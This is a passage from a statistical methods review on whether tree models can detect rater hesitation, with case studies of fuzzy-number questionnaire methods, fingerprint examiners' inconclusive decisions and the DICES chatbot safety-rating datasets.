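As a result, a fuzzy number can be far from the answer it represents. In one application described below, a student chose 5 on a five-point scale and the method produced a fuzzy number centred at 3.4. The student's 5 affected the result only through the estimated traits, which also depended on the student's answers to three other questions. Two people with the same estimated traits get identical fuzzy numbers for an item, even if one chose 2 and the other 5.

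The method can therefore miss a rater's hesitation over a single reply. Ana hesitated over the reply about household cleaners, but if she is decisive about most replies, and other raters were decisive about this one, the model will give her a narrow fuzzy number for it. Calcagnì and colleagues say that their measure no longer represents a rater's actual confidence in a particular answer, and they recommend other methods for measuring hesitation over single items.

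Flaws in the model can also make a rater look uncertain. Elif is firm in her judgements, but she judges the whole exchange, including the user's question. A tree that has no term for the question cannot predict when she will flag a reply, so it will tend to give her spread-out probabilities and therefore a wide fuzzy number.

### A simulation with artificial response times

The calculation works reasonably well if the analyst has chosen the right tree. Calcagnì generated five-point ratings from a tree, fitted the same tree to them and compared the estimated fuzzy numbers with the true ones. On an agreement index with a maximum of 1, the centres scored between 0.78 and 0.90 and the widths between 0.90 and 0.95. Both improved with more people and more items. The test does not show whether the widths are related to hesitation.

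Calcagnì and colleagues addressed this question with response times, reasoning that hesitant people take longer to answer. They generated artificial ratings and times from an existing model in which the logarithm of the time depends on the item, the person's general speed, random error, and the sum of the answers' squared probabilities. The last term makes people slower when several answers are about equally likely. They then fitted a tree to the ratings alone, calculated the precision of each fuzzy number, and used that precision to predict whether each answer was faster or slower than the median for its item.

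The measure of success was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen fast answer as more likely to be fast than a randomly chosen slow one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Averages over 1,000 artificial datasets ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the condition. AUC was higher for questionnaires with more items, and the number of respondents made little difference.

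The sample sizes and numbers of items are uncertain. In the journal version, the design description lists 50, 100 or 150 respondents and 5 or 20 items, while the results table lists 50, 150 or 500 respondents and 5 or 15 items. Either set gives the reported 24 conditions.

The response times in Calcagnì and colleagues' simulation came from a formula, not from people, and the formula already assumed that spread-out probabilities slow people down. They call the simulation an external validity check, but it shows that a tree can partly recover, from ratings, the probabilities they used to generate both the ratings and the times. The artificial ratings did come from an ordered model, so the method had some success even when the tree was not the true model.

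The assumed effect of hesitation on speed was also very large. In the weaker of the two settings, the average coefficient on the sum of squared probabilities was −10.5. Moving from three equally likely answers to one certain answer raises that sum by two thirds, which lowers the logarithm of the time by 7. All else being equal, the hesitant answer therefore takes about 1,100 times as long as the certain one, or 18 minutes instead of one second. In the stronger setting, the ratio is above 800,000. Hesitation would have a much smaller effect on real response times, so an AUC of 0.65 under these conditions is not encouraging.

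The AUC doesn't show the direction of the relationship either. For each item, a regression was fitted to the same data to determine whether high precision went with fast or slow answers, so a consistently reversed relationship would have produced the same AUC. Under this procedure, even a useless predictor would average slightly above 0.5 (roughly 0.57 with 50 respondents).

The simulation also could not test whether the method can tell a hesitant rater from a decisive one who holds the same views, which is the difference between raters A and B. The simulated people had a position on one trait and a general speed, but no separate tendency to hesitate. The fitted tree likewise used one trait and one item parameter for all nodes. In a three-category tree, a single probability π therefore determines the probabilities of the three answers, which are 1 − π, π(1 − π) and π². A person's centre and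 precision on an item both follow from π, so two people with the same centre must also have the same precision.

### Students who faked their answers

Two of the four applications to real data compare situations that Calcagnì and colleagues expected to differ in decision uncertainty. In one, 484 students at the University of Padua answered a questionnaire about how well they understand other people's feelings. Researchers had randomly assigned 237 of them to answer honestly and 247 to answer as if applying for an attractive job. Calcagnì and colleagues analysed four questions, each answered on a five-point scale. They predicted less uncertainty in the job-application group, because people who want to make a good impression tend to give stereotyped answers.

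As predicted, the fuzzy numbers in the faking group had higher centres, higher precision and smaller areas. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, the instructions probably caused the difference. However, the higher precision need not mean that the fakers hesitated less.

The variance of a group's answers is the sum of the variance between people's centres and the average variance around each person's centre. The published answer frequencies imply that this total was nearly the same in both groups, at about 0.40, 0.57, 0.81 and 0.49 for the four questions in the honest group and 0.39, 0.57, 0.79 and 0.51 in the faking group. If the model estimated less variance within each person in the faking group, it must also have estimated larger differences between people. The estimates show this, as the trait that governs the choice between the lower and upper halves of the scale had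 a standard deviation of 1.37 logits in the honest group and 7.59 in the faking group.

A standard deviation of 7.59 logits is implausibly large. Only 1% to 14% of the fakers, depending on the question, chose the lower half of the scale. With so few answers there, and only four questions per person, the estimated probabilities can easily move towards 0 and 1, which raises the precision. Some of the apparent certainty may therefore be an estimation problem. In the honest group, two of the three traits correlated at −0.99, which also suggests that four questions were too few for a tree with three traits.

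Faking also cannot show that a measure of decision uncertainty is correct, because it may raise or lower that uncertainty. In the companion paper, Calcagnì simulated faking by replacing a share of the answers with faked ones. A fuzziness index with a maximum of 1 rose from about 0.60 with no faking to 0.81 when three quarters of the answers were at risk of replacement. He calls this rise expected because he takes more faking to mean more decision uncertainty. Both findings can be right, since replacing answers partly at random adds noise, while coached answers may become more uniform.

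### Moral dilemmas and a contradictory reading

The other expected difference was between two moral dilemmas. In "footbridge", a pedestrian pushes a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would have killed five workmen. In "transplant", a head physician kills a healthy man and uses his organs to save five patients. Calcagnì and colleagues predicted that respondents would be more uncertain about the physician than about the pedestrian, because the physician's professional duties add a conflict of roles. Behnke, Strobel and Armbruster (2020) had surveyed 1,004 mostly German-speaking adults for *When the killing has been done*. Calcagnì and colleagues analysed how strongly 500 of them felt disappointment, disgust, contempt and anger towards the person who killed.

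They report that the results matched this prediction too. Yet the fuzzy numbers for "transplant" had higher median precision and smaller median areas than those for "footbridge", a pattern they had interpreted as reduced uncertainty in the faking study. By the method's own definition, people were typically more certain about the physician in "transplant". They also mention that precision varied more between people for "transplant" and that some individual fuzzy numbers were wider, but neither observation changes the comparison of medians. The peer-reviewed journal version contains the same contradiction.

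That result makes sense if the prediction was wrong. Ratings of negative emotion were higher for the physician, and ratings near the top of a scale have little room to vary. Most people may have condemned him strongly and with little doubt.

The original survey by Behnke and colleagues measured uncertainty more directly, by asking participants to rate how difficult each scenario was to judge, from 0 to 6. Among the four scenarios in their main analysis, "footbridge" was the most difficult, with a mean of 3.05, compared with 1.29 for the scenario in which an architect kills his boss out of resentment. People found judgement hardest when their negative feelings and their sympathy for the killer were about equally strong. Calcagnì and colleagues did not compare their fuzzy numbers with these ratings, although doing so would have tested the method against real people's own reports of uncertainty.

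Behnke and colleagues recorded emotions on a seven-point scale, but Calcagnì and colleagues describe a five-point scale and do not say how they converted the ratings. The conversion could matter because merging categories changes the variance.

### Comparisons with scales that record uncertainty

In the remaining applications, the same people answered in two formats, one of which recorded their uncertainty on each item. In the first, 70 people rated the quality of a restaurant and its service on 13 items, using both an ordinary five-point scale and a computerised fuzzy rating scale. On the fuzzy scale, raters mark the range of answers that fits their judgement, then a further range to show how confident they are. Together, the two ranges form a fuzzy number that raters draw themselves.

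The second involved 72 young drivers in the Trentino region of Italy, who answered eight items about how angry other drivers make them. One of the two response formats was the Dynamic Fuzzy Rating Scale, which builds a fuzzy number from mouse movements and response time. A person who moves back and forth between options before clicking gets a wider fuzzy number.

In both studies, the centres of the fuzzy numbers did not differ detectably between the tree method and the alternative. The tree method produced wider fuzzy numbers with larger areas, and they varied less from person to person. Calcagnì and colleagues had predicted the greater width because their method draws on a person's whole pattern of answers. They conclude that the tree captures a component of uncertainty that arises while people form an opinion, which the other scales mostly miss.

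The comparison of average widths does not support that conclusion. A variance calculated from a model and a range drawn on a screen do not measure hesitation in the same unit, so one can be wider than the other for reasons unrelated to the raters. Calcagnì and colleagues describe several ways to turn the same probabilities into a fuzzy number, and these give different widths. The fitted trees may also have contributed to the difference, because both used a single latent trait, and whatever that trait failed to explain would have made the probabilities more spread out.

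It would be more informative to test whether the same people, or the same items, came out as uncertain under both methods. If drivers with wide fuzzy numbers from the tree had also moved the mouse hesitantly, that would be good evidence that the tree measures hesitation. Calcagnì and colleagues had the data to check this but report only the differences in averages. They interpret the tree's result in the driving study as a stable response style across all the items, and the mouse-based result as hesitation in giving the final answer. If they are right, a wide fuzzy number from the tree describes a rater's habit, and a developer could not use it to find which replies raters struggled with.

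Calcagnì and Lombardi's *A Probabilistic Tree Model to Analyze Fuzzy Rating Data* applies a tree to fuzzy answers that people give directly. The tree models the steps by which people express their uncertainty, instead of inferring it from a single ticked answer.

A follow-up study did use real response times. Cao and Calcagnì (2022), in *Jointly modeling rating responses and times with fuzzy numbers*, analysed 160 people's answers to 14 questions about depression. They gave each fuzzy number an extra parameter, ω, which makes it fuzzier when it falls below 1:

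ω = F(median time for the item) − F(this person's time) + 1

F is the share of respondents who answered within the given time. It is about one half at the median, and ω runs from nearly 1.5 for the fastest person to 0.5 for the slowest. The formula therefore makes slow answers fuzzier. Combining ratings and response times this way may be useful, but it doesn't test the tree's own estimate. To test it, Cao and Calcagnì would have had to calculate the fuzzy numbers from the ratings alone and then check whether the people with the widest ones had taken longer to answer.

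## Fingerprint examiners and the inconclusive answer

To test whether a tree model captures hesitation, it would help to have people's own reports of how hard each answer was and second answers from the same people months later. Questionnaire studies rarely collect either, but researchers have collected both from fingerprint examiners. The examiners' work also resembles rating AI outputs, because trained people judge something other than themselves, may decline to reach a conclusion, and differ in how readily they decline. Unlike a safety team, though, the researchers have the correct answers, because they know which prints came from the same finger.

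### The Black Box data

A print left at a crime scene is called a latent print, a term unrelated to latent traits. Examiners compare this print with a reference print from a known person. In the FBI's Black Box study, published in 2011, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744. The study is called "Black Box" because the researchers recorded the examiners' answers without observing their reasoning.

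Each examiner first saw the latent print alone and decided whether it was clear enough to use. If not, the answer was "no value" and the task ended. Otherwise, the examiner saw the reference print and chose "individualization" (the same finger), "exclusion" (different fingers) or "inconclusive". Examiners who chose "inconclusive" also gave a reason. "Close" meant that the features supported a match but not strongly enough, "insufficient" meant that there was too little information, and "no overlap" meant that the two prints showed different areas of skin. Examiners also rated the difficulty of the comparison, from "obvious" to "very difficult".

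*Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) analysed the resulting 17,121 answers. Of these, 4,907 were inconclusive and 3,947 were "no value", so examiners declined to reach a conclusion slightly more than half the time. Most examiners gave 20 to 40 inconclusive answers, but a few gave as few as 5 or as many as 60.

The published error rates do not show this. They were 0.1% for false matches and 7.5% for false exclusions. Luby and colleagues write that these rates excluded the inconclusive answers. Luby and Kadane (2025), in *A Variance Decomposition Approach to Inconclusives in Forensic Black Box Studies*, give a more exact account: the inconclusives counted towards the total number of comparisons but never as errors, so every one of them lowered the error rate. The rates change greatly under other rules:

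| True source of the prints | Inconclusives removed | Inconclusives in the total, never errors (published) | Inconclusives counted as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different fingers | 0.2% | 0.1% | 21% |
| Same finger | 14.2% | 7.5% | 55% |

Luby and Kadane call the last rule obviously extreme, because an examiner who cannot read a smudged print is right to say so. Knowing which finger left a print does not settle whether an examiner should have reached a conclusion. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, accept that there is no absolute standard for settling this and rely on the collective judgement of other examiners.

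### A tree with five decisions

Luby and colleagues avoid scoring inconclusive answers as right or wrong. Their tree has five nodes:

| Answer | Node 1: no value | Node 2: insufficient | Node 3: leans towards a match | Node 4: commits to a match | Node 5: commits to a non-match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No value | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| Insufficient | 0 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Close | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
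| Individualization | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| No overlap | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| Exclusion | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

Node 3 represents the judgement about the prints. The other four nodes represent what Luby and colleagues call "willingness to respond with certainty". The tree can have separate paths for "close" and "no overlap" because examiners recorded these reasons instead of choosing a single "unsure" category.

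Each node has a Rasch equation, in which the logit of outcome 1 is θₖᵢ − bₖⱼ for examiner i, pair j and node k. With pₖ as the probability of that outcome, the six answers have these probabilities:

P(no value) = p₁

P(insufficient) = (1 − p₁) × p₂

P(close) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × p₃ × (1 − p₄)

P(individualization) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × p₃ × p₄

P(no overlap) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₅)

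P(exclusion) = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × p₅

The true source of the prints enters only through the item parameters:

bₖⱼ = β₀ₖ + β₁ₖXⱼ + εₖⱼ

X is 1 if both prints came from the same finger and 0 otherwise, and ε covers everything else about the pair, such as smudging. Because the model doesn't mark any answer as correct, the θs describe an examiner's tendencies rather than skill.

The tree's weak point is how it classifies "no overlap". Luby and colleagues count this answer as leaning towards a non-match, reasoning that a latent print with no counterpart in a nearly complete reference print probably came from another finger. Luby and Kadane instead group it with "insufficient" because they think it supports neither conclusion. If they are right, node 3 records a leaning towards a non-match for some examiners who had no leaning.

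### Where examiners differed

Examiners varied most at nodes 1, 4 and 5, which concern whether a latent print is usable and whether to commit to a match or a non-match. They varied less in whether they leaned toward a match or a non-match. The print pairs varied more than the examiners. At node 1, the examiners' θs ran from about −6 to 6, while the pairs' parameters ran from about −10 to 20. For example, item 368 had a value of −8.99 at node 1, and every examiner who saw it answered "no value".

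Luby and Kadane used a single Rasch equation for whether an examiner reached any conclusion, then compared how much examiners and print pairs varied. Examiners accounted for 7% of the combined variance when the prints came from the same finger and 20% when they came from different fingers. These shares depend on the test materials. The Black Box researchers deliberately included poor prints, and the resulting wide range of quality makes the pairs' share large.

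The same calculation for a study of bullets gave examiners much higher shares, 37% for bullets from the same gun and 87% for bullets from different guns. Those figures exclude examiners who never ruled out a gun on the basis of fine individual marks. Some of them may have been following a rule, since the FBI does not let its own examiners rule out a gun on that basis without access to a firearm of the same make and model. An examiner bound by such a rule may not be hesitant, but a node for willingness to commit would still record strong reluctance, as it would for the nurse who always answers "unsure" about contracts.

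In *A method for quantifying individual decision thresholds of latent print examiners*, Luby (2023) fitted a shorter tree to the fingerprint data. Its nodes were whether the examiner answered "no value", whether they answered "inconclusive", and whether a definite conclusion was correct. Examiners again differed mainly at the first two nodes. Their tendencies to answer "no value" and "inconclusive" correlated at only 0.36, so a single reluctance score would miss much of how an examiner behaves. The corresponding correlation for the fingerprint pairs was 0.71.

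Luby also added a quality score that software had calculated for each latent print. Prints with higher scores received fewer "no value" and inconclusive answers, which suggests that the item parameters reflect something real about the prints. The true source also predicted "no value" answers, although examiners gave those before seeing the reference print. Luby says this is probably because more of the same-finger pairs contained very poor latent prints. The coefficient for true source therefore partly depends on how the researchers assembled the test.

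### An unexpected "close"

The five-node tree also gives probabilities for individual answers. Examiner 55 judged item 556, a pair from different fingers, to be "close". Luby and colleagues put the examiner's and the pair's estimated parameters into the equations and obtained:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | 0.78 |
| Close | 0.20 |
| No overlap | 0.01 |
| No value, insufficient, individualization | below 0.005 each |

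Exclusion was both the most likely answer and the correct one. Luby and colleagues suggest that an answer like this could be flagged as "due to examiner indecision".

The probabilities suggest another explanation, that Examiner 55 misjudged the pair and was then cautious enough to avoid a false match. The chance of leaning towards a match at node 3 was about 20%. After that, the chance of committing to a match was below 3%, so "close" was almost certain. An examiner who leaned the other way would have chosen "exclusion" about 99% of the time. The unlikely step was therefore the judgement that the prints looked alike.

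Examiners will also give an answer with a probability of 0.20 one time in five, so a laboratory that flagged every such answer would flag a lot of ordinary variation.

### Comparison with ordered models

An ordered model can place the answers on a line from "no value" through "inconclusive" to "conclusive". Luby and colleagues compared a three-node tree with three versions of this model, all of which allowed for differences in how examiners use the categories. On an index that penalises complexity, where lower is better, the tree scored 12,484 and the best ordered model 13,976. The tree mispredicted 12% of the answers used to fit it, compared with 14% for that ordered model.

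The models' predictions differed most for five pairs on which examiners had split between the two ends of the scale. For item 427, 13 examiners answered "no value", 3 answered "inconclusive" and 13 correctly chose "exclusion". Two of the ordered models predicted "inconclusive" for all five pairs, although it was the least common answer for each, while the tree predicted "exclusion". Ordered models tend to place divided items in the middle, even when few people gave the middle answer. The tree's single predicted answer does not show the split either, but the tree can represent it as a nearly even choice at node 1.

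### Reported difficulty as a check

If an even split at a node reflects hesitation, examiners should find those comparisons hard. Luby (2019) tested this in a doctoral dissertation, *Accounting for Individual Differences among Decision-Makers with Applications in Forensic Evidence Evaluation*, using branch propensities. These are the logits θ − b at each node, and they are zero when the split is even. Luby and colleagues report that examiners tended to rate items as more difficult when the propensities were near zero.

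This is better evidence than a simulation can provide, because the difficulty ratings came from the people who made the decisions. But it is not fully independent, because Luby fitted the tree and the difficulty ratings in one joint model, so the ratings could have influenced the propensities. That influence was probably small, because in a simpler joint model of right and wrong answers, adding the ratings barely changed the other estimates.

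The simpler model also shows why raw difficulty ratings are hard to compare. It places each rating on a scale according to

g × (θ − b) + h + f

where θ − b is the logit of a correct answer, g is the strength of its link with reported difficulty, h is the examiner's habit of reporting more or less difficulty than others, and f is the same tendency for the item. Many examiners had values of h clearly different from zero. Luby and Thompson (2022), in *Modeling Covarying Responses in Complex Tasks*, likewise found that examiners differed in how they reported difficulty and that these differences appeared unrelated to their skill. One examiner's "difficult" may be another's "medium".

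The relationship also doesn't show that a tree can detect one person's hesitation. The pairs vary much more than the examiners, so they account for most of the differences in propensity. A tree might identify the prints that nearly everyone finds hard but fail to identify which of two examiners struggled more with the same print.

### The same examiners seven months later

Ulery and colleagues tested 72 of the examiners again after about seven months. Each judged 25 pairs from the original test without being told that they had seen them before. Luby and colleagues report how often examiners gave the same answer:

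| First answer | Repeated |
|---|---|
| Exclusion | 90% |
| Individualization | 89% |
| No value | 85% |
| Inconclusive | 68% |

Examiners were also less likely to repeat a definite answer when they had found it hard to reach. They repeated 92% of the individualizations they had rated medium or easier, but only 69% of those they had rated difficult or very difficult. For exclusions, the figures were 88% and 70%. The difficulty ratings therefore helped predict whether examiners would change their answers, which supports using the ratings to check a tree model.

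Most changes were to or from an answer short of a firm conclusion, and changes were concentrated on pairs that examiners also disagreed about with one another. For pairs from different fingers, examiners disagreed with their own earlier answers about 70% as often as they disagreed with one another. Much of the apparent disagreement between examiners therefore came from individual examiners being inconsistent. Ulery and colleagues attribute much of this inconsistency to borderline cases, in which examiners must sort evidence that varies continuously into definite categories.

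The reasons for inconclusive answers were much less stable. Examiners repeated 51% of their "no overlap" answers, 44% of "close" and 21% of "insufficient". The five-node tree uses these reasons to distinguish leaning towards a conclusion from refusing to commit to one, so its estimates for nodes 2 to 5 partly reflect distinctions that examiners do not make consistently. Luby and colleagues say they left the reasons out of the three-node tree partly because of this inconsistency.

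In the 2023 paper, Luby used the tree fitted to the original answers to predict the retest. Its error rate for inconclusive decisions was 20.1% on the original data and 27.8% on the retest. For exclusions of prints from different fingers, the rates were 4% and 6.4%. Some loss of accuracy was unavoidable, because examiners repeated only 73.5% of their decisions, classified as "no value", "inconclusive", "correct" or "error". The retest also deliberately included many earlier errors, most of which the examiners did not repeat. A more direct test of the tree would be whether examiners most often changed the answers with the lowest predicted probabilities.

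Researchers could repeat such analyses on newer data. *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026) describes a 2022 study in which 156 examiners each judged 100 pairs. The examiners' answers are public.

### Limits for harmfulness ratings

Harmfulness ratings usually provide much less data than the Black Box study, which had about 100 answers per examiner and 20 to 25 per pair of prints. Even with that much data, Luby warns that the estimates may be too uncertain for some uses. Many of the answers also provide little information about the examiner, because nearly everyone agrees about a very clear or very poor print. This problem is worse for safety raters, who may each see only a few borderline replies.

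Fingerprint examiners also share a profession and a widely recommended procedure, and the test recorded the "no value" decision before showing them the reference print. The tree's first node therefore corresponds to a real first step. A one-click harm rating has no such step, and raters may have different ideas of what they are judging.

Safety ratings differ from fingerprint comparisons most in that they lack an agreed truth. Luby was able to check examiners' accuracy, and found that those who more often declined to conclude were slightly less accurate when they did reach a conclusion. Nobody can make the same check for harmfulness without first deciding whose judgement counts as correct. If a safety rater never answers "unsure", a tree can estimate how unusual that is, but not whether the rater is perceptive or careless.

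## Chatbot safety ratings with an unsure option

To fit a tree to safety ratings, an analyst needs many answers from each rater and many raters for each reply. Few safety teams collect both, but the DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) datasets contain both. Every safety question also had an "unsure" option, so the data can help show whether "unsure" is a middle level of harm or a separate decision not to give a verdict.

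### The DICES datasets

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, took 1,340 conversations from a pool of about 8,000. All of them are adversarial, which means that a person was trying to provoke the chatbot into an undesirable reply. None is longer than five turns. The conversations form two sets with different raters:

| | DICES-990 | DICES-350 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 990 | 350 |
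| Raters recruited | 173, in the US and India | 123, in the US |
| Raters removed for poor work | 13 | 19 |
| Ratings per conversation | 60 to 70 | 104 after removals |
| Safety questions | 24 | 16 |

By comparison, Aroyo and colleagues write that most annotation tasks use three to five raters per conversation. They recruited raters of varied gender and country for the larger set, and of varied gender, age and ethnicity for the smaller one. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) applies a similar design to AI-generated images, with 1,000 prompts.

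The safety questions cover harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy breaches, such as promoting a brand. Raters answered "no" (safe), "yes" (unsafe) or "unsure". They were asked to judge the chatbot's last reply, with the earlier turns as context, but Aroyo and colleagues describe the questions as asking whether "the conversation" contains harm. If the raters saw similar wording, some may have judged only the reply, as Dev did in the household cleaners example, while others judged the whole conversation, as Elif did.

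Raters first answered a question about whether the conversation was in English, comprehensible and on a familiar topic. Their responses could help explain the unsure answers. If the unsure answers come mostly from raters who didn't know the topic, they reflect missing knowledge rather than moderate harm.

Aroyo and colleagues removed raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) studied the combined data in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*. They also looked for raters who were unusually slow or who disagreed with the others unusually often, then checked those raters' answers by hand. These are reasonable ways to find careless raters, but very hesitant raters can also be slow, or can give every conversation the same label by always answering "unsure". The remaining data may therefore understate how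 much raters differ in hesitation.

DICES-350 also includes an expert safety label for every conversation. The expert and the majority of raters disagreed on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. This gap may only mean that company experts apply a stricter standard than the public, so the expert labels can't be treated as correct answers in the way the known answers in the fingerprint study can.

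### Sixteen answers in one label

Most analyses of DICES use a single overall label for each rater and conversation. The label is "unsafe" if the rater answered "yes" to any question, "unsure" if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and "safe" if every answer was "no". In DICES-350, just over 60% of the 36,400 labels were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

The 6% is hard to interpret as a rate of hesitation, because a rater can get the label "unsure" after fifteen confident answers and one doubtful one. Among the labels without any "yes", about 9% were "unsure". If the sixteen answers were independent, an unsure rate of 0.6% per question would produce that. Unsure answers probably cluster in the same conversations, so the rate per question may well be higher. However, the rule doesn't count an "unsure" answer if the rater also answered "yes" to another question.

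The rule also places "unsure" between "no" and "yes", whatever raters meant by it, because the overall label is the highest answer a rater gave when "no", "unsure" and "yes" are coded as 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a rater is unsure about misinformation in 10% of conversations, however harmful they are. The same rater answers "yes" on harmful content in 5% of the mild conversations and 80% of the extreme ones, and "no" to everything else. If the answers are independent, the overall label will be "unsure" for 9.5% of the mild conversations but only 2% of the extreme ones. The rater is equally unsure in both groups, but the merged labels make uncertainty appear to fall when harm is obvious, as an ordered model predicts. A fair test would therefore have to use the answers to the separate questions.

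### Who says "unsafe"

Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 overall labels from 252 raters. They used Bayesian multilevel models, which are regressions in which every rater and every conversation has its own adjustment. Their model is an ordered model with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. It adds up a score for each rating:

η = conversation effect + rater effect + demographic effects

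and compares that score with two thresholds, t₁ and t₂:

P(safe) = Φ(t₁ − η)

P(unsure) = Φ(t₂ − η) − Φ(t₁ − η)

P(unsafe) = 1 − Φ(t₂ − η)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A higher η makes "unsafe" more likely and "safe" less likely.

Age had the clearest demographic effect, with younger raters saying "unsafe" more often. Ethnicity mattered mainly in combination with other characteristics. Compared with White raters, East Asian women were less likely to say "unsafe" and South Asian women were more likely to, though the plausible values for the latter effect include zero.

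The experts' ratings of the degree of harm, from "benign" through "debatable" and "moderate" to "extreme", also predicted the labels well. For Indigenous raters, the estimated probability of saying "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White raters it differed by only 11 percentage points. There were only ten Indigenous raters, so these figures could change a lot with a different ten. The finding that Indigenous raters without a college education said "unsafe" more often is even less certain, because it is based on only some of the ten.

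Homan and colleagues also express many effects as odds ratios, which they obtained by exponentiating the model's coefficients. For instance, they write that one group is 3.12 times more likely than another to report unsafe content. Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio in a logistic model but not in one based on the normal curve, so the estimated probabilities are a better guide to the size of the effects.

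Raters differed almost as much as the conversations did, even after the model accounted for demographics. On the scale of η, the standard deviation was 0.81 among raters and 0.87 among conversations (the published table lists the exponentials of these values). Raters therefore account for about 47% of the combined variance, compared with 7% to 20% for the fingerprint examiners.

### What the order assumes about "unsure"

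Homan and colleagues coded "safe", "unsure" and "unsafe" as 0, 1 and 2. This coding assumes that "unsure" lies between the other two on a single scale, and that whatever makes a rater less likely to say "safe" also makes that rater more likely to say "unsafe". The three answers need not be equally spaced, because the model estimates the thresholds from the data.

This limits what the demographic results can show. Suppose one group of raters often answers "unsure" where others answer "safe", but flags as many conversations. Because the model has only one effect for the group, these raters will appear somewhat more inclined to see harm, even if they are equally inclined to see it and just less willing to give a definite answer.

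The published thresholds are 1.10 and 1.35, only 0.25 apart. The probability of "unsure" peaks at about 0.10, when η is halfway between them. The model therefore implies that even a very hesitant rater judging a very puzzling conversation would answer "unsure" at most about one time in ten.

In one of Homan and colleagues' examples, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully answered that it would be there when the user returned. Of 104 raters, 35 called this safe, 61 called it unsafe, and 8 were unsure. The split followed ethnicity to some extent, with 70% of the Black raters and 36% of the White raters calling it unsafe. The average score of 1.25 is close to the code for "unsure", although most of the raters disagreed with one another without reporting any doubt.

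Given that 35 raters said "safe", the ordered model's published thresholds and the spread between raters imply about 8 unsure answers, and 8 were observed. But a tree in which raters answer "unsure" 6% of the time, whatever the harm, would predict about 6, which is too close to tell the models apart from this conversation. A conversation that 90% of raters call safe would be more informative, because the ordered model would predict about 3 unsure answers and the tree would still predict about 6. That difference is small for one conversation but would be easy to see across dozens.

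### Five raters and 100 conversations

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues (2025) used part of DICES-350 to demonstrate the many-facet Rasch model. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish used the same ordered model to adjust ratings of news summaries. Niu, Bradley and colleagues randomly selected 5 raters and 100 conversations and analysed six answers per conversation, coded 0, 1 and 2. Five answers covered the five subjects of the safety questions, and the sixth was the overall label.

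The raters' severities ran from −0.83 to 1.66 logits, a range of 2.49. Severity here means reluctance to give high scores, so the most severe rater, R5, found almost no harm, and the most lenient, R4, found the most. At each step up the scale, R4's odds of giving the higher answer were about 12 times R5's. "No" and "yes" are two steps apart, so R4's odds of answering "yes" rather than "no" were about 145 times R5's. If R5 answered "yes" to a question once for every 100 times they answered "no", R4 would answer "yes" more often than "no".

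Pairs of raters gave exactly the same answer 28% to 63% of the time. But each rater was consistent according to the model's fit statistics, which compare a person's answers with the model's predictions for someone of that severity. Niu and colleagues conclude that the raters differed in how they perceive harm and were not simply making errors. The fit statistics can't establish this, because a person who clicks "no" without reading is also highly consistent.

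R5 flagged almost nothing, which could reflect a high bar for harm or a lack of attention. Niu and colleagues describe the dataset as having 123 raters and do not mention leaving out the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. If Niu and colleagues drew their five raters at random from all 123, there is a 57% chance that at least one came from those 19.

The six answers also did not seem to measure one thing. A statistical test for the number of underlying factors suggested three, and a single-factor model fitted badly. Agreement depended heavily on the subject. On a reliability index that normally runs from 0 to 1, political affiliation scored 0.62 and policy breaches only 0.03. Two raters' answers about policy breaches correlated negatively, at −0.17, so a single severity value cannot describe how those raters differ. If the subjects are separate dimensions, one harmfulness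 value per reply is not enough, and neither an ordered model nor a tree with a single trait at its second node would be adequate.

Niu and colleagues go further and suggest that raters saw some kinds of harm as opposites. They base this on an average correlation of −0.14 between the residuals, which are the differences between the answers and the model's predictions. This is weak evidence, because a model that estimates a conversation's position from the same answers tends to leave negatively correlated residuals anyway.

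Including the overall label complicates all of these results, because the merging rule calculates it from the other answers and it is therefore not a separate judgement. This guarantees that it is the easiest item to get a "yes" on, as Niu and colleagues found, and helps to explain why it correlated almost perfectly with the single factor. Including it also violates local independence, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. Niu and colleagues interpret their separation index as showing "at least ten" distinct levels of rater severity, although there were only five raters.

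The range of 2.49 logits shows that raters can differ greatly in severity, but with so few raters, we can't infer much from it about how severity varies across the other 118. Niu and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of the method, and it works well as one.

### An answer that is never the most likely

Niu and colleagues also plotted how likely each answer was at every level of harm. As harm increased, the most likely answer changed directly from "no" to "yes" and was never "unsure". They conclude that the scale works in practice like a yes-or-no question, and suggest either merging the categories or giving raters a clearer definition of "unsure".

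The plot mostly reflects how rarely raters choose "unsure". In this type of ordered model, the middle answer is never the most likely if the first threshold, τ₁, is higher than the second, τ₂. The thresholds usually fall in this order when few people choose the middle answer, whatever they mean by it. In Homan and colleagues' model, "unsure" also cannot be the most likely of the three answers, because its probability is at most 0.10.

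A rare answer can still be informative. If 30 of 104 raters were unsure about a conversation and the rest split evenly between "safe" and "unsafe", "unsure" would be the least common answer, but it would be about five times as common as usual, and a developer would want to know why. Merging the categories would remove the only direct sign of hesitation in the data. The plot gives a reason to doubt that "unsure" works as a middle level of harm, because a useful middle level should be the most likely answer somewhere along the scale, but it does not show that "unsure" has no meaning of its own.

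### Where the two models disagree

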